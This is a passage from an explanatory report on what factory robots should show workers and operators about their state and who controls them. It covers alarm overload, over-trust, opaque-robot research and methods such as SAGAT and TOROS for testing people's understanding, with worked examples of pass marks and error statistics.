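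Cutting alarms can reduce operators' awareness of what the system is doing. The usual reference on alarm systems is EEMUA 191, now in its fourth edition as *Alarm Systems* (2024). According to the Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016), following EEMUA 191's recommendations may mean removing nine alarms in ten, and organisations struggle to do this without losing situation awareness. *Principles for alarm systems design* describes a partial remedy, a small set of "key alarms" that stay available and usable during an overload and include every important safety alarm. In the example factory, the alarm for a lost connection to a robot's safety controller could have a fixed place on the screen that no other message can cover.

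The tone that warns people in the aisle has the same weakness if it sounds 200 times a shift. The robot could sound it only when the scanner detects someone, but then anyone the scanner missed would not hear it. The band of light on the floor should therefore appear before every movement, whatever the scanner detects.

### Trusting a wrong message

Giving a reason for a request makes it more persuasive, even when the request is mistaken. If a robot's screen shows "Aisle clear, release the stop?", the operator may agree without checking the aisle, and the robot may have misread the aisle because its scanner window was dirty.

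*How humans comply with a (potentially) faulty robot* reports an exploratory experiment on this problem in an industrial setting. The robot had only partial information, so some of its requests to the human operator could be wrong. The experimenters varied two kinds of transparency: information about the robot and its task ("robot-to-human"), and information about what the robot knew about the person ("robot-of-human"). Adding the second kind to the first changed how people complied with the robot, how much they trusted its signal, and how much risk they perceived. Their performance and speed also varied with the level of transparency, but their mental workload did not.

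An employer who tested a new display by measuring only workload would therefore have missed the change in compliance. The total number of requests people follow is also a poor measure, because a good display should lead them to accept sound requests and refuse wrong ones. A trial with the factory robot should include some deliberately wrong requests and record separately how often people accept the sound requests and how often they refuse the wrong ones.

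Displays on the outside of driverless cars carry a similar risk. A car might light a sign for pedestrians as soon as its software decides to give way. If the brakes then respond late, a pedestrian watching the sign instead of the wheels may step in front of a moving car, even though the sign correctly showed the software's decision. The factory robot should therefore report a stop only when a sensor confirms that the wheels and arm have stopped. It should also describe only its own condition, for example with "STOPPED, MAY MOVE", and leave the decision to cross to the worker. A message such as "CROSS NOW" encourages the worker to rely on the robot's assessment of the whole aisle.

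Appearance affects trust too. IEEE's *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (2025), by a study group on human-shaped robots, warns that a lifelike form leads people to expect far more intelligence than the machine has. Visitors to the Munich museum understood the small humanoid figure better than coloured lights, but the figure could have this drawback. An employer who likes such a figure should check whether workers start to assume that it has seen them.

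### Warnings in place of guards

A status lamp is cheaper than a scanner and easier to add than a slower arm, so a maker may be tempted to count the lamp as protection and leave out a more effective measure. This reverses the order of risk reduction, in which information comes last.

Process engineers limit how much they rely on a warning for safety. Under alarm guidance reposted in Instrumentation Tools' *Alarm system management procedures*, a company that claims its alarm fails less than one time in ten must treat the alarm and the operator together as a safety-related system and build that system to a set level of reliability. A white paper from Digital Refining says some plants assume an unrealistic failure rate for the operator, especially where alarms arrive faster than anyone can handle.

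Hypothetically, suppose the factory robot's arm would injure someone 100 times during its working life without protection. A lamp that fails one time in ten would reduce that to 10 injuries. A scanner that fails one time in 1,000 would reduce it to 0.1, and using both would reduce it to 0.01 if they fail independently. If workers grow so used to the lamp that it fails half the time, the expected number of injuries rises to 50 with the lamp alone, but only to 0.05 with both. The lamp is still worth having, but the robot is not acceptably safe without the scanner.

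A buyer can check whether warnings are being used in place of physical protection by asking the maker to repeat the risk assessment as if every lamp, tone and screen were switched off. If the remaining risk is too high, the robot needs a better guard or a safer design. The Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* argues for protection that does not depend on the robot's AI being right, such as zones around people that the arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake.

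### Information an intruder could use

Disclosing what a robot's sensors cover, how its safety zones change, or how it accepts commands can help someone get past it or interfere with it. IEEE's study group lists malicious control and covert surveillance among the risks of humanoid robots, which, like the factory robot, sense constantly and connect to networks. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies, most of which dealt with physical safety and fewer with cybersecurity.

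The best remedy is to give each group the information it can act on. A worker on foot needs to know where the arm can reach and how to behave there. They can learn this from an instruction such as "Stay outside the yellow line and do not crouch behind trolleys", without a map of the scanner's field. The certifier and the technician need the map, and can get it through a restricted document or a login. A screen in the aisle should only display information, with no connection that could be used to send the robot commands.

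The maker must tell the employer about remaining risks, so security doesn't justify hiding a weakness from them. Security is also a poor reason to leave a weakness in place, because keeping a gap in the robot's sensing secret doesn't stop a worker from walking into it by accident.

### Stopping or explaining at the wrong moment

Someone who presses "why did you do that?" may expect the robot to pause and answer. The factory robot stays upright when it stops because it has a wide wheeled base, but a robot that balances on two legs may fall. IEEE's study group puts the average humanoid at 163 centimetres and 66 kilograms, and notes that one that loses power could fall and trap whatever is underneath.

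Safety standards commonly require that a stop introduce no new hazard. A walking robot may have to take another step, recoil or swing part of its body before it is stable, and any of those movements could hit someone. The study group also found no test method for showing that a robot's balance functions work as safety functions.

Signals designed for a wheeled robot would mislead people beside a balancing one. "Power off" means that workers can walk past a wheeled robot, but if a humanoid is still standing, it could mean that the robot is about to fall on them. An employer who uses both kinds needs different signals for each, or at least different training.

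Engineers can keep the power on until the robot is stable. Digit, a humanoid from the American company Agility Robotics, has a category 1 stop. When someone presses the emergency stop, the motors stay powered until the robot can come to rest without falling, and then the power goes off, according to heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. A newer model, Digit 5, detects people and avoids them, stops or sits down, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*. A worker who has never seen a robot drop to its knees might think it has broken down and go closer, so the employer should explain this behavior in advance.

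No finished standard covers factory robots that actively balance. According to BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless trucks excludes them, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving about, and the standard for personal care robots does not cover industry. ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. ISO lists it as a committee draft under consultation, so makers can currently claim compliance only with a draft. DIN, the German standards body, records that work on a European version began in January 2026. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025) projected that the standard would be completed within four years. The draft excludes robots whose speed and direction are controlled only by a remote driver. A second part, not yet written, is to cover how companies install these robots.

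Wheeled robots have a milder form of the same problem. Gill-Lakhowal points out in *Physical AI Safety* (2026) that stopping a physical action midway can create new risks. The remedy is to define approved "exit states" for each action, then test them by withdrawing the robot's permission to act at random moments and comparing its behavior with the plan. If the factory robot is lifting a heavy part over the aisle, its exit state might be the part resting on the robot's base and the arm folded. The "why" button should read the answer from the log and show it on a screen outside the arm's reach, without ever interrupting the lift.

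### The argument for opaque robots

Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey (2023) argue in *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?* that a robot sometimes helps its human partner most by withholding information, even when both want the same result. They call a robot opaque if the person ends up with the same belief about it whatever type of robot it is.

Their model is a game in which a person and a robot act at the same moment, for a fixed number of steps, and share one score. The robot knows its own type, for instance "capable" or "confused". The person starts with a probability for each type and revises it after seeing how the robot moves. The value of a situation is:

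V(s, b) = r(s) + max Σ b(θ) × V(s′, b′)

Here s is the state of the task, b is the person's belief, r(s) is the immediate reward, and b(θ) is the probability the person gives to robot type θ. The sum runs over the types, and s′ and b′ are the state and belief that follow for each one. The maximum is over the person's action and one action for each type of robot. Because the calculation includes the next belief, it includes the benefit of informing the person whenever that leads to a better score.

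In the simplest example, one block lies at position 0 and another at position 2. The team starts at 0.6 and has five steps. It scores 1 for finishing at the near block, 2 for the far block and nothing anywhere else. At each step, the person can stay still or move the team 0.2 either way, and the robot adds a movement of 0.1, which can be in either direction if it is capable but only towards the near block if it is confused. The person thinks there is a 20% chance that the robot is capable.

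If the team commits to the far block, it gets there only if the robot is capable, so the expected score is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The near block always scores 1, so the best policy for both types of robot is to head for it, and the person never finds out which type they had.

Whether hiding the robot's type is better depends on how slowly the person learns. If one movement were enough to identify the type, the person could set off towards the far block, carry on if the robot came along, and turn back in time for the near block if it did not. The expected score would be 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so revealing the type would be better. Similarly, in simulations by Sagheb and colleagues, opacity was more often the best policy when the interaction was short or the person learned slowly, although in very short interactions it could be best even with an ideal learner.

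They then tested the idea on people. Online, 30 participants shared control of a simulated car with a robot for three steps at a time. They scored higher with the opaque robot overall and in the passing and turning tasks, but not clearly in parking. In a laboratory, 13 participants each built eight towers with a robot arm that was either capable or confused. They identified the arm's type 75% of the time when it was transparent, but only 48% of the time when it was opaque, which is no better than guessing. Even so, they scored higher with the opaque arm. Neither group clearly preferred one kind of robot.

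The scoring of the towers explains much of this result. The team gained 0.5 points when both partners picked the same block and lost 0.5 when they did not, while a taller block added only 0.1. Matching therefore affected the score ten times as much as choosing a taller block. The opaque arm chose the same block whatever its type, and Sagheb and colleagues suggest that this consistency helped people predict it. Its choices did not reveal its capabilities, but anyone beside the arm most needs to know what it will do next.

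The argument also assumes that the robot informs people through its movements, which takes time away from the task. A lamp or a screen doesn't slow the arm down. The scores measured success at the task, and although the passing task rewarded avoiding a collision, nobody could be hurt. A worker who is only walking past shares no task with the robot. For the factory robot, the study is a good reason not to add elaborate gestures to a quick handover, but it doesn't justify leaving off the amber lamp.

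Later research on "legible" behaviour, meaning actions chosen to reveal a goal, mostly favours moderate disclosure. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) found that teams worked more efficiently when their agents could act legibly. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), 20 people rated a robot at three levels of legibility. They gave medium and high legibility similar ratings for collaboration, and some found the most explicit motion intuitive but rated it lower as a partner. Neither result contradicts the 2023 model, in which the benefit of legibility depends on how long people work together and how fast they learn.

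### Bad disclosure or bad design

Many designers would answer that most of these harms come from poor design, not from disclosure. Winfield and colleagues' definition requires information to be honest and in a form that is meaningful to the person who receives it. A barrage of 275 alarms is hardly meaningful, and using a lamp in place of a guard is a fault in the risk assessment. The nuclear control-room experiments fit this view, since crews did better with information beside each component and worse with separate screens for an automatic agent. Withholding information also has risks. *Through the Clutter* (2024), on robot arms in crowded spaces, describes an unclear robot goal as a safety hazard, and several of the workers killed by robots had approached a machine that seemed to be at rest.

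This answer is convincing for attention, substitution and timing, because the designer can keep the information and change how much is shown, what it is used for or when it appears. It is less convincing for security, because an accurate description of a gap in sensing is as useful to an intruder as to a technician. People can also over-trust a well-designed display, because the more often it is right, the less reason they have to check it and the less prepared they are when it is wrong.

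The claim that only badly designed disclosure makes operation less safe risks becoming true by definition. If every harmful message counts as badly designed, no accident could be evidence against disclosure, and the claim doesn't help designers decide in advance which messages to avoid. A more useful rule would require anyone who wants to withhold information to name the harm the message would do and the person who will receive the information instead.

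### Adapting disclosure to the situation

A screen could also show more at some times than at others. *Understanding automation transparency and its adaptive design implications in safety–critical systems* (2025), by Saghafian, Vatn and colleagues, reviews 14 empirical papers and reports a shift from constant, high transparency towards transparency that adapts to people's needs. The review starts from the premise that operators' workload rises suddenly and their decisions suffer when something unexpected happens and they cannot understand the automation.

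Researchers increasingly recommend adaptive displays, but that does not show that the displays are safer, and the earlier results were mixed. Adaptive displays also create a new source of misunderstanding. If the software removes a message because it classifies the operator as too busy, the operator may think the problem has gone away.

The factory robot can avoid most of this by adapting its display to its own state, which it can measure, rather than to a guess about the operator's mental state. During normal driving, the operator's map shows each robot's mode, power and next movement. When a robot has been halted for two minutes, the map shows the cause and possible remedies beside its symbol. Mode and power always stay visible. The signals in the aisle should not adapt at all, because a worker who passes twice a day needs each colour to mean the same thing every time.

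### Deciding item by item

An employer can decide what a factory robot should disclose by examining each item of information separately, much as process engineers review alarms. For alarms, the IChemE Safety Centre recommends a facilitated review by a team from several disciplines, with input from operators and a written reason for every alarm. The team reviewing the robot should first ask whether a safer design or a guard would make the item unnecessary. It then works out who needs the information, when, and through which channel, and what happens if it is wrong or missing.

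| Item | Who needs it | When | Channel | If it is wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The arm may move | Anyone beside the robot | Whenever it stands still with power on | Amber lamp and "MAY MOVE" | Someone may step within reach; the scanner must still stop the arm |
| Next movement | Anyone beside the robot | Three seconds before | Light on the floor; a tone if the scanner detects someone | Someone may step the wrong way; if the plan changes, the robot waits and signals again |
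| Who is directing it | Operators, and anyone beside it | All the time | Label on every control screen; a lit "REMOTE" sign on the robot | Two people may each think the other is driving; the robot must obey only one |
| Reason for a stop | Operator | Once the robot is in an exit state | Control-room screen | The operator may clear the wrong fault; a restart still needs a check that the area is empty |
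| Scanner window dirty | Operator and technician | At once | Alarm | The scanner may miss someone; the robot must stop by itself |
| Map of the scanner's field | Certifier and technician | During assessment and repair | Restricted document | People may stand where the scanner cannot detect them; a test on the factory floor must confirm the map |
| Estimated chance that an object is a person | Investigator | After an incident | Log | The investigation may blame the wrong cause |

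The last column matters most. In the row for the amber lamp, a failure could put someone within reach of a live arm, so the team has to confirm that the scanner protects a worker who never sees the lamp. If it doesn't, the maker has to redesign the robot or build the lamp as a safety function.

The dirty window example shows why the order of the questions matters. An alarm alone would leave the robot running on a poor sensor until somebody responded. If the robot stops by itself, the alarm only has to call a technician to clean the window, and a slow response reduces production without making the robot less safe.

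The figure in the last row, such as "person: 62%", belongs in the log, although many engineers would want it on the operator's screen. The operator has no good use for it while the robot is running, because the robot should stop for anything that might be a person. Showing the figure would only tempt someone to overrule the robot. An investigator can use the logged figure to compare what the robot detected with what was really in the aisle.

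Messages that each seem reasonable can still add up to too many. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests taking the past month's or year's alarms and working out how the proposed changes would have affected them. The employer can do this with the robot's records, counting the alarms each operator would have received in every ten minutes and the tones in every shift. If the count is too high, the team should start with the few alarms that repeat most often, such as those from a sensor that flickers on and off beside a busy doorway. Repairing that sensor removes hundreds of alarms without withholding any information from the operator.

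## Testing whether people understand who is in control

An inspector can confirm that the factory robot has an amber lamp and a line on the operator's screen naming who is directing it. To find out whether anyone understands them, the employer has to ask people questions with known answers and count the mistakes. There is no agreed way to do this. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) notes that testers have no single standard method or metric for situation awareness, even though systems under test must often maintain or improve it.

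A test of whether people understand who is in control needs a record of who was actually in control, suitable participants, staged changes of control, questions, and a way to score the answers. The tester also has to choose how to measure understanding, because people are poor judges of their own understanding.

### Preparing the test

The tester needs a record of the robot's actual state that doesn't depend on the display, so they log each change and its time directly from the robot's controllers. They also record what the lamp and screens showed, because a wrong answer can have two causes. If the screen shows "idle" while the motors are live and the operator answers "idle", the operator has read the screen correctly but its data are wrong. If the screen shows "waiting, motors live" and the operator still answers "idle", the wording or layout has failed.

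Participants should resemble the people who will meet the robot: new and experienced operators from every shift in the control room, and regular workers, temporary staff and visitors in the aisle. Nobody who helped design the display should take part. *Transparency Assessment on Level 2 Automated Vehicle HMIs* (Liu, Figalová and Bengler, 2022) found that people who had used partly automated driving systems understood the cars' displays better than people who had not. The tester should therefore report results for operators and bystanders separately, since operators' good results could hide bystanders' poor results.

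The staged sequence should cover all six states and the changes between them. The robot might arrive at a cell by itself and wait, then move off under remote control, go into a protective stop when someone steps out, and return to automatic mode. Some changes should happen while the participant is looking elsewhere, and some should break the robot's usual pattern. For example, if the robot normally stands in one corner with its power off, the tester should leave it there with its motors live. Otherwise, a participant who ignores the lamp and assumes the usual state will score well.

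Participants also need to do their normal work during the test. *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) found that situation awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose among people operating unmanned vehicles on an inspection task. Operators should therefore handle their usual orders and alarms, and workers on foot should carry their usual boxes. The live arm must stay behind a fence, or the tester must use a simulation.

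### Asking and scoring

The tester turns the four control questions into questions with definite answers. According to *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, good questions are relevant and clear, and their answers are easy to mark right or wrong. "Do you feel informed about the robot?" fails this standard, while "Can the arm move now without anyone restarting it?" meets it. When a person is driving remotely, the right answer to "What will it do next?" may be "whatever the driver decides". Participants can answer the question about stopping the robot by pointing to the nearest stop button.

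People who guess will get half of all yes-or-no questions right, so testers should offer several answers, including "don't know". A worker who doesn't know whether a robot arm is live will probably keep away from it, but one who is wrongly certain that it is off may step within reach. The tester should therefore ask participants after each answer how sure they are, for instance on a scale from 0 to 100.

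Response time matters because a correct answer can come too late. The robot's three-second warning leaves a worker about two seconds to notice and understand it. The tester can therefore let bystanders see the robot for two seconds, block their view and then ask the question. This also avoids counting the time they take to speak.

### Pausing the work to ask questions

The method with the most evidence behind it is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Mica Endsley introduced in 1988. The tester freezes a simulation at unpredictable moments, hides the displays, asks participants about the situation and compares their answers with the actual state of the simulation.

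Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, examined 14 reviews that covered at least 477 studies and 38 measurement tools. Across 152 studies, SAGAT detected 85.5% of the differences that researchers expected to find, for example between two display designs. Among the 64 studies that used it as intended, the figure was 94%. Some of the others had asked questions only at the end or combined all the answers into one score. Moens and colleagues recommend the following procedure:

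- Give participants three to five practice runs.
- Wait at least three minutes before the first freeze, then freeze at random, three to six minutes apart.
- Use at least two or three freezes in each scenario, and keep each one to two minutes or less.
- Ask about 10 to 15 questions per freeze, covering perception, comprehension and projection.
- Hide the displays and any other cues.
- Keep separate scores for each level of awareness and each freeze.

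In a simulated control room with five robots, the tester could pick three at random at each freeze and ask the four control questions about each, or 12 questions per freeze. Operators could not prepare by watching only one robot.

SAGAT has weaknesses too. The evidence for its validity comes from reviews by Endsley, and critics argue that one of them selected results by statistical significance and so overestimated how well the scores predict performance. Moens and colleagues are less worried about relying on one reviewer, because the reviews cover more than 200 studies by many researchers. The questions may also change what people attend to. After the first freeze, an operator knows that the tester cares who is driving, and may start to check.

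Testers cannot safely freeze work in a real aisle or control room. The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the work running and the displays visible. The tester asks one question at a time and measures how long the answer takes. SPAM detected only 64% of expected differences. It also made performance or workload worse in six of 15 studies, while none of the 11 studies that checked SAGAT for this found such an effect. Participants may put off a SPAM question until they are less busy, so the tester can miss the moments when they understand least.

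For the factory robot, hiding the screens tests whether an operator already knows who is in control, while leaving them visible tests how quickly the operator can find out. An operator who has to intervene within a second or two needs to know already.

### Why people misjudge their own understanding

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), in which participants rate their own awareness after a task, takes far fewer resources. It doesn't interrupt the task and can be used in a real factory. However, most studies that compared SART with SAGAT or SPAM found no significant correlation between the scores.

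Moens and colleagues conclude that self-ratings mainly reflect people's confidence. These ratings also tend to vary with workload. In one study that measured both the accuracy of people's answers and their confidence in them, participants who rated themselves higher on SART were more confident but less accurate.

People's ratings of their own awareness can mislead because people cannot report what they failed to notice. A worker who thinks a waiting robot is switched off has no reason to give a low rating. People who succeed at a task also tend to rate their awareness highly even when it was poor, so someone who has just walked past a live arm unharmed may do the same.

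The Transparency Of RObots Scale (TOROS), a questionnaire that Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2024, measures how transparent a robot seems. People rate 26 statements from 1 to 7, grouped into illegibility ("I am unsure what the robot does"), explainability ("The robot provides clear explanations for its actions") and predictability ("The robot's next steps are clear to me"). To develop the scale, the researchers showed 322 people pictures of a robot heading for a charging station and showed 901 others videos of a humanoid robot called Pepper. Viewers rated the more transparent version of Pepper about two points higher.

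TOROS can therefore show that one design seems clearer than another. But none of its statements concern who is directing the robot or how to stop it, and none has a right answer. A worker can strongly agree that the robot's next steps are clear and still expect the wrong one. In the experiment with pictures, making the robot more predictable also raised its scores for explainability and legibility, so a designer can't tell from a low score on one of these qualities what to fix. English, German and Italian speakers also used some statements differently, so comparing scores across languages is risky.

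The questionnaire's timing is also a problem, because people fill it in after the robot has finished, when its behaviour may seem more predictable than it was. Angelopoulos and colleagues expected this hindsight bias to raise the predictability scores, though they still found a clear difference between the two versions. They have not yet validated the scale with people beside a real robot.

*Automated Driving System HMIs*, from Eindhoven, presents a questionnaire closer to the control questions. It covers whether a car's automation gives users clear and unambiguous information about its state and what they may or must do.

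Self-ratings are still worth collecting alongside questions with right answers. If bystanders rate the robot as very clear but get the questions wrong, the employer has found over-trust that it would have missed with either measure alone.

### The Munich method for driving displays

Liu, Figalová and Bengler, of the Technical University of Munich and the University of Ulm, designed their method to measure what drivers actually understand. Each of the 33 participants saw ten pictures of displays from BMW, Tesla and Volkswagen cars that can steer and control their speed while the driver supervises. For each picture, participants pressed "Yes, I understand" or "No, I do not understand" as fast as they could. They then answered five questions: whether the system was controlling the speed, whether it was steering, whether it had detected the vehicle ahead, whether it had detected the lane markings,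 and whether the driver could activate the automation.

The method combines accuracy and speed in a score called functional transparency:

functional transparency = A × (1 − t / t_max)

Here A is the share of correct answers, t is the time the participant took to press the button, and t_max is the longest time anyone took. A participant who presses "No" scores 0.

The three brands did not differ significantly. Participants also rated how easy each display was to understand, and these ratings correlated only weakly with the measured scores (0.25, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The ratings were higher than the scores for every brand, among both experienced and inexperienced drivers, but this comparison exaggerates the gap because the score falls with every second a person takes, even if all the answers are right. The weak correlation is better evidence that people misjudge their understanding.

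Liu's doctoral dissertation, *Transparency Assessment of Automated Vehicle Human-Machine Interface* (2024), develops the method and distinguishes "true" from "perceived" understanding. Improving only perceived understanding may increase trust and acceptance without making driving safer.

The single score can rank a fast operator who makes a dangerous mistake above a slower one who makes none. Suppose the slowest participant takes 10 seconds. One operator gets four of five questions right after 2 seconds and scores 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Another gets all five right after 4 seconds and scores 1 × 0.6 = 0.60. The first ranks higher, even if the one wrong answer was that a live arm could not move. If the slowest participant had taken 20 seconds, the same two performances would have scored 0.72 and 0.80, and the order would have reversed.

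A reviewer of Liu and colleagues' paper suggested analysing accuracy and time separately, which would avoid this. The same reviewer objected that after answering the five questions for one picture, participants knew what to look for in the rest. A worker in the aisle gets no such hint, so a tester should ask each bystander about only one or two encounters, or at least analyse the first answers separately.

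The method's most useful step for a designer may be the last, in which participants mark the icons they relied on. Some thought a Volkswagen icon meant that the car was steering itself, when it stood for a lane assistant that intervenes only when the car is about to cross the line. In the factory, the tester can ask people what they based each answer on, to find out whether they are misreading a lamp or ignoring it.

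### Watching people take over

To test what operators do as well as what they know, a tester can also stage an event that requires someone to intervene, then record whether the operator takes over, how quickly, and what they do first. Liu describes research in which drivers of partly automated cars sometimes failed to notice that the automation had switched off. To find out whether operators in the control room make the same mistake, the tester has to include changes of control that don't set off an alarm.

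Moens and colleagues warn against using performance as a proxy for situation awareness, because other things also affect performance. An operator may press stop because an alarm sounded, without knowing which robot caused it. Another may understand everything but respond late because of a phone call.

How well people take over from a system can also differ from what they think of it. In a driving experiment that Liu describes, some drivers saw a display of how uncertain the automation was. They took over with more time to spare before a collision than the other drivers, but found the display demanding and frustrating. An employer who relied on the drivers' ratings might have rejected the display.

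Bystanders don't take control of the arm, but the tester can watch where they walk. With the power locked out and the lamp showing "MAY MOVE", the tester marks the arm's reach on a floor plan and counts how many people walk into that area.

| Method | What it measures | Main weakness | Best use with the factory robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGAT | What people know when the work stops and the displays disappear | Needs a simulation; the questions may direct attention | Operators in a simulated control room |
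| SPAM | How accurately and quickly people find an answer while working | Adds to the work; people may delay answering | Operators whose work cannot stop |
| SART | How aware people feel they were | Follows confidence, workload and outcome | Finding overconfidence |
| TOROS | How transparent the robot seems | No right answers, and nothing on control | Comparing opinions of two designs |
| Munich method | Correct answers, reduced for slowness | One score mixes mistakes with delay | Early tests with pictures of lamps and screens |
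| Observed takeover | Whether people act correctly and in time | People can act correctly without understanding | A final check on operators |

### A paused test of shared control

*Legible Shared Autonomy* (June 2026) shows what a paused test can reveal about a robot that shares control with a person. Twenty participants used a game controller to steer a dot on a screen towards one of two objects. The objects were so close together that both lay in almost the same direction from the starting point. Software inferred which object the person wanted and added its own steering. The standard version steered along the most direct path. Two "legible" versions also favoured movements that would make sense for the inferred object but not the other.

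Each participant completed 15 trials, five with each version. Halfway through every trial, the simulation paused and the participant answered two questions: "Did the robot understand your intention?" and "What goal did the robot infer?"

| Version | Said the robot had understood | Named the inferred goal correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 38 of 100 trials | 54 of 100 trials |
| Medium legibility | 96 of 100 trials | 96 of 100 trials |
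| High legibility | 99 of 100 trials | 99 of 100 trials |

Guessing between two possible goals would give about 50 correct answers in 100, so people learned almost nothing from the standard version's movements about what the software had inferred. Medium legibility removed nearly all the uncertainty, and the difference between medium and high legibility was not significant.

The second question is a good model for a test of control because its right answer is recorded in the software. The first is weaker because "yes" is correct only if the robot has understood. The experiment also did not directly test cases in which the software was confident and wrong. If the software is nearly always right, a participant can score well by naming their own goal every time, without reading the robot's movements. *Legible Shared Autonomy* warns that clear, forceful assistance could make a mistaken inference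 harder for a person to ignore. A tester of the factory robot should therefore make the software pursue the wrong goal in some trials and see whether the remote driver notices.

Fifteen people then used a real robot arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 centimetres apart. The experimenters relied on ratings and behaviour rather than pausing these trials, partly because stopping the arm midway could have put participants at risk. With legible movement, participants rated the arm as more intuitive (8.3 out of 10, up from 5.1) and put 27% less effort into steering, though each trial took 12% longer. The drop in effort suggests people handed over control once they saw the arm was going the right way. But it doesn't show how many correctly identified the goal, so the direct evidence of understanding comes only from the simulation.

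### An invented test with a score of 95%

The following test is invented. In a simulated control room, 24 operators each answer ten questions about the factory robot. They get 228 of 240 right, or 95%, and the maker reports that operators understand the display.

Forty of the questions concerned the state "waiting but energised" (16 operators were asked two of them and eight were asked one). Operators made nine of the 12 errors on these 40 questions, an error rate of 22.5%, compared with 1.5% on the other 200. In all nine, the operator answered that the arm could not move until someone restarted it. An operator who believes this may send a technician to clear a jam beside a live arm.

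The overall score also depends on the mix of questions. Only one question in six was about the waiting state. If half of all real encounters are with a waiting robot, the same error rates would give a score of 88% instead of 95%, without any change in what the operators understand.

The team can correct for this by weighting each error by its consequences. Suppose it gives 100 points to an error that could injure someone and 1 point to one that only wastes time, such as treating a switched-off robot as live. The team then compares the display with a second design.

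| | First design | Second design |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 228 of 240 (95%) | 220 of 240 (92%) |
| Errors that could injure | 9 | 1 |
| Errors that waste time | 3 | 19 |
| Weighted total | 903 | 119 |

The second design has more errors but is much safer. The weights are a judgement, and the team should take them from the robot's risk assessment. It should also set a separate limit on dangerous errors, because enough small improvements can still offset one serious fault in a weighted total.

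The operators' confidence and the distribution of errors help identify the remedy. If most of the nine operators were sure of their wrong answers, the display is misleading them, and reminding them to check it will not help. If they were unsure, they may lack a clear signal. Nine errors from nine people suggest a problem with the display, whereas nine errors from five people on the night shift may suggest a problem with their training.

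### What a test without errors can prove

Suppose the maker improves the display and tests 20 new operators, and none of them mistakes the waiting robot for a safe one. The true error rate could still be well above zero, because 20 people may all happen to get it right.

If a share p of all operators would make the mistake, each randomly chosen operator has a chance of 1 − p of getting it right. The chance that n independent operators all get it right is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

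(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 20 operators are tested and none makes the mistake, the maker can claim with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 14% of operators, or one in seven, would make it. If the true rate were higher than that, a test of this size would have less than a one in 20 chance of finding no errors.

| Independent participants, none of whom makes the error | Upper limit on the error rate, with 95% confidence |
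|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Dividing three by the number of participants gives a quick approximation. To show an error rate below one in 1,000, the maker would need to test about 3,000 people, so no practical test of a lamp can give the assurance that engineers expect from a scanner.

In the formula, n is the number of people tested, not the number of answers. Someone who thinks amber means "off" will probably think so every time, so one person's answers are not independent. If 20 operators each answer ten questions without a mistake, n is 20, and using 200 would give a limit of 1.5%, which is too low. *Legible Shared Autonomy* handles this by averaging each person's five answers before comparing the versions. For a safety test, it is simpler to count a participant as failing if they make even one dangerous error. In the invented test, if nine different operators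 made the nine errors, 37.5% of the operators failed.

The limit also applies only to people like those tested, answering under similar conditions. There are several reasons to doubt that this will be true in a working factory.

### Setting the pass mark before the test

The team should set the pass mark in writing before it sees any scores. Otherwise, a team that scores 95% can easily decide that 90% was enough. It should derive the mark from the risk assessment, starting with what happens if someone misreads the robot. The team can tolerate some misreading only if the scanner reliably stops the arm, since no realistic pass mark can make up for a missing safeguard.

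Suppose the team requires that fewer than 5% of bystanders mistake a live robot for a safe one. It could test 59 people and allow no such errors. But if the true error rate is only 1%, the chance that all 59 get it right is 0.99⁵⁹, or about 55%, so a good display would fail almost half the time. If the team instead tests 93 people and allows one error, it can make the same claim with the same confidence, and the good display would pass about 76% of the time. Testing the extra 34 people may cost less than redesigning a display that already works.

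A small factory may not have 59 people to test. The maker can recruit workers from several customers' sites if they have similar jobs and training. An employer with 24 operators can test all of them and retrain those who fail, but the results are weak evidence of whether people it hires next year will understand who is in control.

The written plan should also include the questions and their correct answers, the time limit, and how to count "don't know" and late answers. It should set separate pass marks for operators and bystanders. Questions where a wrong answer would only waste time can have a lower pass mark, such as 90% correct.

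If the display fails, the maker should change it and test it on new people, because the first group now knows the questions. An unchanged display could pass a repeat test by luck. A display that misleads 14% of people has about a 5% chance of passing a 20-person test with no errors, but over five attempts its chance of passing at least once rises to about 23%. The buyer should therefore ask for the results of every attempt, including failures.

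## What tests cannot show in a working factory

Testers run comprehension tests on a robot's display beside a fenced arm or in a simulator, usually with people in their first hour of using it. In a working factory, the arm is live, workers have walked past the robot thousands of times, and the software changes every few months. Testers can only partly make up for these differences.

### Failures nobody can stage

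The most informative test would be to disable the factory robot's scanner without telling the worker beside it, and see whether the amber lamp alone kept them out of the arm's reach. Nobody can run that test, or stage the accident in which a coworker resets a machine while someone is still inside its enclosure. Yet people have died in situations like these, where other protection has failed and a warning matters most.

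Pausing a working plant to ask questions is difficult because halting the robot changes the state the questions are about, and the cells upstream keep producing parts.

*Understanding Workers' Well-Being and Cognitive Load in Human-Cobot Collaboration*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which researchers entered the danger zone themselves. They obstructed a robot arm to imitate collisions and squeezing, and tried to open its gripper during a task to imitate a dropped part. The experiment shows how the machine responds but shows little about how an unprepared worker would react, because the person in the arm's path knew what was coming.

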